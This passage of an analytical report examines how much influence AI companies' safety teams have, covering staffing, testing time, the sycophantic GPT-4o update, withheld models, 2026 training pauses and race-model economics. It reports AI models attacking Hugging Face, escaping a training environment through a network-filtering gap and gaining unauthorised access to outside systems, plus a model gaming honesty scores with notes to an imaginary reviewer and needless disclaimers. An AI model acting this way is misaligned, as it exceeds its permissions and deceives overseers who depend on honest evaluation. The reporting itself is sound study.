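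Replying to Leike, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on testing the models the company was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. If they were right, cutting Superalignment's share of computing power might have been a sensible research decision, but the company would still have broken a public promise without saying so.

### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and Finke fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's publications that was about safety changed over time.

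The result surprised Finke. OpenAI's safety share was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, but the share at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety, was clearly falling. Finke suggested that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

This is weak evidence. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. A reader of Finke's study also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched, so the company's decline may be partly an artefact.

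Better data collection could fix those problems, but companies would still choose what to publish. Another reader objected that frontier labs rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. Safety could therefore make up a much larger share of a company's publications than of its research. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. It publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look low.

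Some safety work stays private too. Shah and Farquhar report that their team hasn't published most of its work on protections for Google's models. The team also advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, and a count of the company's own papers would probably miss many of those. Because there are errors in both directions, Finke's shares are poor evidence of how much research any of these companies devotes to safety, and even weaker evidence of how the companies compare.

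### How many people are enough

Nobody has established what share of staff should work on safety, so it is unclear whether 3% is too low. A percentage is probably the wrong way to set a safety team's size, because the number of people it needs depends mostly on what they have to do.

A company can at least estimate how many staff it needs for dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose it releases six models a year and tests each for biological risk, cyber risk and the ability to speed up AI research. If each test takes four people six weeks, the total is 432 person-weeks a year, or nine to ten full-time jobs, whether the company employs 500 people or 5,000. Doubling the number of releases would raise that to about 19 jobs. If managers allow only two weeks for testing before each launch, the company needs 36 people at once instead of 12, although the amount of work is the same.

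The workload in other safety jobs grows differently. Abuse-prevention staff have more to do as users and attackers multiply, though software can do much of the screening. Outside evaluators can take over some of the testing.

Nobody knows how many people or how much computing power alignment research needs. OpenAI said that Superalignment might not succeed in four years. A team of 25 could be plenty if the problem needs one good idea. But if it needs thousands of large experiments, 25 people with 1% or 2% of the computing power are too few, and hiring another 200 wouldn't help much without more chips.

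A team is too small or too poorly equipped if it can't carry out the plan its own company approved, which is a more practical test than its percentage of the company. By Kahn's account, Superalignment failed this test. What was left of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team also failed it in its last months.

There is also a good argument that a safety team's authority matters more than its size. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to get it computing power. He was also OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, but he stopped working there after voting to fire Altman in November 2023. Five sources said that the team then had more trouble getting computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of several safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, complained to Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence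 were being "increasingly marginalized". Hiring more of them might not have improved their standing in the company.

The Superalignment case doesn't fit the argument perfectly. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage existed from the start, when Sutskever was still one of the most powerful people at OpenAI. If so, even a co-founder's support wasn't enough to get the team what the company had publicly promised.

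OpenAI now uses a similar argument for merging its safety organisation into research. Its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote in a note to employees quoted by The Next Web that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Forty people with that role might well prevent more harm than 200 whose reports executives can ignore.

Even someone with the power to stop a launch needs test results to know when to use it. Two or three people at xAI, however senior, could hardly produce those results for biology, cybersecurity and alignment before every release.

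## Whether safety findings change what companies release

AI companies have delayed, restricted and withdrawn models over safety concerns. They have also launched models on schedule after hurried testing, and at least once despite their own testers' doubts. Safety findings therefore do sometimes change a release, but it's much harder to say how often.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) provides the closest thing to a statistic on this question. It surveyed 152 people who work on checking algorithms for bias, errors and other harms, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of these 56 auditors, 80% had recommended changes to an AI system that were not then made. About half said they lacked the power they needed to require specific changes before deployment, and 65% lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time.

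The 80% figure is the share of auditors who had ever had a recommendation ignored, not the share of recommendations that companies ignored. Suppose companies ignore one recommendation in ten. An auditor who has made 15 recommendations then has a 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup> ≈ 79% chance of having had at least one ignored. The survey result therefore fits companies that rarely ignore recommendations about as well as it fits companies that usually do.

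Only 12 of the auditors said they worked inside the company they were checking, so the survey is also weak evidence about corporate safety teams. Internal reviews do sometimes stop a product entirely. One example in the survey paper is Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Individual releases are better evidence, because for some of them we know what the safety staff wanted and what the company did.

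### How long testers get

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished that July, three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first and that safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in one week despite complaints from some employees.

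The party is weak evidence, since companies often plan celebrations early. OpenAI's side largely confirmed the week of testing, which makes it better evidence. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule was "squeezed" and said the team did not want to repeat it. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

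Nobody in the Post's account says that executives ignored a dangerous test result. Most employees expected the model to pass. In April, the team had also persuaded the chief technology officer and other leaders to agree that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version OpenAI released, but probably not the release date. But the plan would have worked only if a problem showed up within a week and the Safety Advisory Group recognised it quickly. The team had warned the group that it would have little time to study the results.

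Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report compared GPT-4, released in March 2023, with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources blamed the change on OpenAI's wish to keep up with its competitors.

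According to Windows Central's account of the same report, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. If o3 had equally hard-to-find abilities, testers with only a few days would probably have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that it wasn't "very fair" to say the company had reduced its testing. This defense has some merit. In an afternoon, software can run a set of questions that once took experts weeks, and GPT-4's six months of testing may have included a lot of work building tests that OpenAI could later reuse. But an automated test only measures what somebody has already thought of measuring, so it is a poor substitute for two months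 of exploring a model whose abilities nobody knows yet.

Automation also doesn't address two of the other complaints. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to find out how dangerous they could become if someone else did the same, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also worked on unfinished versions of models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical to the final ones. When the company revised its framework that April, former safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update but complained that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models.

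OpenAI did follow its formal procedure. In the system card (technical report) for o3, it states that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and decided that the model did not reach the High threshold in any category. So the advisers apparently had no finding for executives to overrule. The complaint is about the evidence the advisers received. A team can lose much of its influence before the launch meeting if it doesn't have time to find anything worth reporting.

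GPT-4 is a reasonable example of a company accepting a long delay for testing. OpenAI had a model far ahead of its previous one and let testers examine it for months before selling it. It's unclear how much of that time was for safety, because companies also use the months before a launch to make a model more helpful and reliable.

Short testing periods were still common in 2026, at least for outsiders. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports complaints from some external evaluators that they get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed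 protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments, but evaluators can hardly provide much of that protection in a few days.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a company releasing a model despite a warning involves a fairly ordinary update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

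OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

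Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.

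OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions and launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Companies rarely admit to overruling their own testers, so this account is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete. In OpenAI's defence, the warning was vague, and a company that cancelled every update that made some tester uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers before deciding whether to launch. Delaying a personality change by a week would have done little harm compared with the risk of giving bad advice to hundreds of millions of people.

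The testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't say that any of them belonged to a safety team. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI put quantitative results ahead of expert judgement than that its executives overruled safety staff. The researchers on emotional reliance are closer to a safety team without influence, because they were working on a relevant problem but had no test in the process that decided the launch.

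The testers' doubts had no effect on the April launch, but they helped to change OpenAI's rules for later ones. OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) to track progress, without letting the results block a launch. It now promised to treat these problems, along with problems of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good.

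### Models that companies held back

In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 and initially withheld the full one, because it was worried about misuse. Many people thought this overcautious, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and the critics were probably right that it posed little danger. But the safety concern clearly changed the release, whether or not it was correct. This was an easy case, though, because OpenAI had no commercial products then and lost little by waiting.

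The delay of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, Sam Altman announced that summer that OpenAI needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it to their own computers. But this was the second delay in four weeks, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released a rival open model, Kimi K2, the same week. OpenAI might also have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. The delay was short, as OpenAI released the model that August, and without knowing what the tests found we can't say how much of it was due to safety.

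Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a stronger case, because the company published both the finding and the decision. According to the model's system card, early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Before most employees could use it, staff therefore spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, which Anthropic had never done before. The model passed, and employees got access on 24 February.

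Further tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners who would use it for defence. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

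According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Firstpost reported that the company had just removed the policy's requirement to pause training when a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic made one of the most restrictive release decisions since GPT-2 soon after loosening its written rules. This is good evidence that safety findings can affect releases even when no rule requires it, but without such a rule, executives are free to decide differently next time.

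The restriction may also have helped Anthropic commercially. It brought the company a great deal of attention and gave some very large companies a reason to work closely with it. By September, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, describes it as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. The safeguards block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or pass them to other models. Mythos Preview itself remained available only to the partners. The concern about cyberattacks therefore affected who got which capabilities, and with what safeguards, more than whether Anthropic sold powerful models at all.

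### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI says that in August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other training and research continued.

The delays and extra computing that OpenAI accepted make it less likely that its pause was purely for show. The company stopped some research immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August for more secure computing environments. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to these environments. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

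The Chinese outlet Yicai quoted commenters who suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders may be unable to tell a safety pause from one made for other reasons. The attack on another company gave OpenAI an obvious safety reason to stop, so it is less plausible here than for the open-weight model that the company would have paused anyway, but other reasons could still account for part of the delay. Altman said that OpenAI expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later ones.

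Another criticism is that OpenAI acted too late. In July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the attack might already have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. On 7 August, about two weeks later, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. If the experts were right, OpenAI paused because of a real attack, when safety tests should have led it to pause earlier.

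Two other pauses that year also followed failures that tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees saw it fail in new ways. Staff turned those failures into tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Then on 20 September, a month after OpenAI had described its stronger security, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in network filtering. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

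Anthropic staff seem to have intervened earlier and more often. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a decision in February to discard three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic went back to a version that predated these habits and changed the training tasks.

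In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as loopholes and faulty set-ups, and returned them to training only after someone had fixed them. This is an unusually clear measure of the checks' influence. But the company also admits that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

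Anthropic's security team also had a good deal of power that spring. It led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work where necessary, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the teams had finished this work by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed in July the incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. After the disclosure, the company paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal cyber evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the security effort and the pauses together.

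Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) is sceptical of all this, because the frontier companies kept training and releasing models while calling for an industry-wide slowdown. That is a fair objection to the claim that the pauses slowed the industry much, but a weaker one to the claim that safety staff changed how the companies trained particular models.

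### Why influence is hard to measure

Outsiders usually see nothing when a safety team prevents a harm. Suppose a team raises 20 serious concerns in a year, and managers act on 15 of them. One of the five they reject leads to a public failure, and journalists find out about the warning. Outsiders now know of one concern, which managers rejected, although managers acted on three quarters of the team's concerns. The company could give the opposite false impression by announcing three of the 15 successes and none of the five rejections.

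Safety teams sometimes influence a model without any disagreement. An alignment researcher might persuade a colleague over lunch to change a training task, months before anyone writes a launch report. If Anthropic hadn't described its February decision, outsiders would have known only that it later released a model to some partners. A safety team that does this early work well may make few recommendations because it has already dealt with most of the problems.

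Even employees can find it hard to tell whether their company has kept its safety promises. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was kept in separate parts of the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

A log of recommendations would settle many of these questions. The invented entries below are for a model that a company plans to launch on 1 June.

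| Safety team's recommendation | Managers' decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block questions about making toxins | Accepted | New filter |
| Add warnings to medical advice | Accepted | New warnings |
| Give cyber features only to vetted customers | Accepted for one month | Narrower launch |
| Wait two weeks to test the model on long tasks | Rejected | Launch on 1 June |

Managers accepted three of the four recommendations at least in part, but rejected the only one that would have moved the launch date. If managers always reject delays, the team may stop asking for them, and its acceptance rate would then rise to 100% while its influence fell. For a log to be useful, staff would need to record each recommendation, and the delay and expense it would cause, before learning what managers would accept.

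The log should also include the planned launch date, the test results, the reason for each decision and the name of the person who made it. These records would help explain delays like the one to OpenAI's open-weight model. If they showed that safety staff had asked for more time before Kimi K2 came out, and that OpenAI's model was otherwise ready, the company's explanation would be convincing. Following up the rejected recommendations would show how often the safety team had been right. For earlier and less formal work, the history of changes to training tasks would be more useful than the log, as Anthropic's month-long freeze suggests.

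Much of this information probably exists already. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 75% for explaining its governance structure, and quotes its rule that leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI could presumably count how often leadership has done each. Publishing the totals would reveal little about how to misuse a model, and the board or a regulator could read the details in private.

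European rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Those reasons needn't include the arguments of employees who wanted the company to wait. The paper adds that far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally. This lack of information matters more now that several of the worst incidents have happened during training and testing.

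Companies may also have a legal motive for not keeping a good log. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers behind the auditor survey that lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm". A written warning that managers rejected could be very damaging in court if the harm it described later occurred. Companies might therefore leave the most important disagreements out of the log unless the law required them to be recorded.

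## Competition for market share and the cost of delay

When a safety team asks for three more weeks of testing, the company can estimate fairly well what it would lose by agreeing. The sales department knows which customers are waiting and which rivals they are talking to. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because the team has to ask before it knows what the tests will find. The harm it worries about may never happen, or may happen years later to people who have never used the product. Competition increases what the company loses with each week of delay, which makes the argument harder for the team to win.

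A team can lose influence in this way even if the executives care about safety. Suppose a rival releases a better model and customers start to leave. The executives refuse the safety team's request for a three-week delay, and nothing goes wrong after the launch, since most launches do no serious harm. The refusal now looks wise, so for the next model the team asks for only one week, or managers won't consider a delay without stronger evidence, which the team would need more time to gather. After a few launches, managers remember the team mainly for warnings about harm that didn't happen, and its head finds it harder to get staff and computing power.

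### When a delay pays

A company that cares only about its own profit should accept a delay if

reduction in the probability of harm × total loss × share of the loss the company bears > lost profit per week × number of weeks.

In an example with invented numbers, waiting three weeks to launch would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. The failure would do $10 billion of damage, and the company would bear 10% of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. On average, the delay saves the company 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.1 = $10 million. But a close rival would take $20 million of the company's profit each week, so waiting costs $60 million and the company launches.

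Suppose the law makes the company pay for all the damage. The same three-week delay now saves it $100 million on average, so it waits. It would also wait if it had to pay for any share above 60%. A third company bears only 10% of the damage but has no close rival, so most of its customers will buy three weeks later. Each week of delay costs it $2 million.

| | Close rival, 10% of the loss | Close rival, all of the loss | No close rival, 10% of the loss |
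|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving from the delay | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of three weeks | $60 million | $60 million | $6 million |
| Longest delay worth accepting | Half a week | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Decision | Launch | Wait | Wait |

The safety team's evidence is the same in all three cases. Most of the $60 million would go to the rival, so society loses much less from the delay than the company does, although users also have to wait for a better model.

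A company worth $100 billion can't pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so even under full liability it bears at most a tenth of such a loss. Liability is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that the most ambitious safety teams work on. It also does little if the executives doubt the team's estimate. If they think the delay would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, the saving under full liability falls to $10 million and they launch. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, so the decision may depend on how much the executives trust the team.

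A company that plans to sell shares to the public may have even more reason to avoid a week's delay. Investors value a fast-growing company partly on its latest results, so a poor quarter just before the sale could cost the owners far more than that quarter's profit. This is an argument from incentives and doesn't show that any particular company hurried a launch for this reason.

### When markets and laws reward safety

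Most industries have ways of making companies bear more of the damage they do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined whether these methods would work for AI. All three were at OpenAI at the time, and Brundage later led its AGI Readiness team.

Markets reward safety if both the company and its customers know how safe its product is, and customers will pay more for safer products. An unsafe product then sells for less and damages the company's reputation. AI meets these conditions poorly, because customers can't inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and even the developer may not know what its model can do.

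Well-informed customers would still care mostly about harm to themselves. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers will pay for brakes that protect them, but a failure could also kill a pedestrian who had no say in which car the driver bought. Liability law can make the manufacturer pay for harm to the pedestrian, and regulation can require good brakes. Without either, companies tend to spend too little on protecting people who aren't their customers. An AI model that helps someone build a weapon is an extreme case of the same problem.

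Askell and colleagues assume, as a useful worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they think this is false. They also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If these advantages are large, a delay costs less than the sales department fears, and the safety team should face less pressure.

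### The race model

Executives at rival companies make the same calculation, so when one company hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically.

In the model, *n* developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, describes capability as how fast a firm could build such an AI with its talent and money if it took no precautions. Each developer then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

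A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures their enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The model looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose one developer reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

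*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because when developers differ greatly in capability, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety, *s*, at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. This is the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. To draw level, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ. It would then get *s* − Δ by winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4.

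In between, each developer knows only its own capability, and the weaker ones take more risks. Putting μ = 1 into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 developers, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 developers, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 developers, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

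The most surprising result is that the race is always safest when developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own, but only at lower enmity. Adding rivals can also sometimes reduce the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak developers take risks in that case, and a weak one is less likely to win when there are five.

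Some of these assumptions fit AI companies. There are few serious competitors, they can test one another's released models, and precautions take time and computing power. But the modelled race has a single finish line, whereas companies release a new AI model every few months. Askell and colleagues think AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a company can lose one round and win the next. Even in that kind of race, companies have a reason to hurry when the gap between them is small, and a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

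The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, the company in fifth place could release a dangerous AI system, and a system could do harm before its release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. The model also makes a disaster equally bad for every developer, whereas a real company may escape most of the harm it causes. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), has a race of many rounds in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly. It goes to the other extreme on risk, putting the risk from cutting corners on the developer that cuts them. Real companies are probably somewhere between the two.

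Neither model includes a safety team, because each treats a developer as a single person who chooses how careful to be. The models can explain why a company is less careful about safety, but not why it closes a safety team instead of keeping the team and ignoring its advice.

Some experimental evidence shows that a race can make people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants racing an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The participants had no boards, regulators or safety staff to answer to, so the experiment doesn't show how much less careful a race makes a company.

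### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Companies have put the same reasoning into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might change its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

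Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review otherwise quite hostile to the company, approves of the clause. The reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thinks a promise to say so publicly is better than no promise, and that the clause could make it easier for the company to admit its safeguards are inadequate.

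One defense of the clause draws on Askell and colleagues, who argue that companies cooperate more readily if they have little to lose when others don't. A company that may relax its rules when a rival cheats takes less risk by adopting stricter rules to begin with. But the rival's customers and investors can also see from the clause that cheating could lead OpenAI to lower its standards, which weakens the case for the rival to show restraint.

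Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's careless release could therefore weaken the safety staff's argument before it reaches executives.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared the risk from their own models with the risk from rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a provision for adjusting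 security when publicly available models with weaker security were about as capable as its own.

Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to establish three things before lowering its safeguards: that the rival's model is dangerous, that its protections really are weaker, and that copying them would add little risk. The first is hard for companies to establish even for their own models. They may not be able to see a rival's protections, since much of the work happens in training. The third is often false. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, doubling its users will probably about double the number of people harmed, however many bad chatbots already exist.

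Standards could also fall gradually. Suppose companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and everyone regards each step as negligible because it raises the total risk by only 3%. After ten steps, the risk is 34% higher. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

The clauses are good evidence that companies want room to respond to competitors, but they don't indicate whether any company has already weakened a safeguard for this reason.

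### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's 2023 promise to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now commits on its own to fairly modest measures, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stronger measures, including security against theft by governments, for the whole industry.

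Anthropic's main stated reason is that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, Semafor reported.

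Another reason for the change, besides competition, was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time such a study was finished, more powerful models were available. Some protections envisaged for future models also looked impossible for one company to build. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR thought the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

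Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise because of competition it expected. By contrast, it had introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, at what it called reasonable cost. This fits the cost-of-delay calculation, because a company can afford an inexpensive safeguard whatever its rivals do but could lose its place in the market during an open-ended pause.

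A further reason, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because that finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule can make an evaluation team less influential if everyone at the company knows the consequences of a bad result. The new policy reduces that incentive, but it does so partly by making those consequences less severe.

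Under version 3.0, Anthropic would still delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. This is close to the leader's choice in the race model, where a developer can be as careful as its lead allows. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and it would delay until it had matched them. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily a delay.

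Neither situation applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

The critics mostly complained about broken trust. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old promise and that breaking it will make cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for making the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, said he had never believed in the policy.

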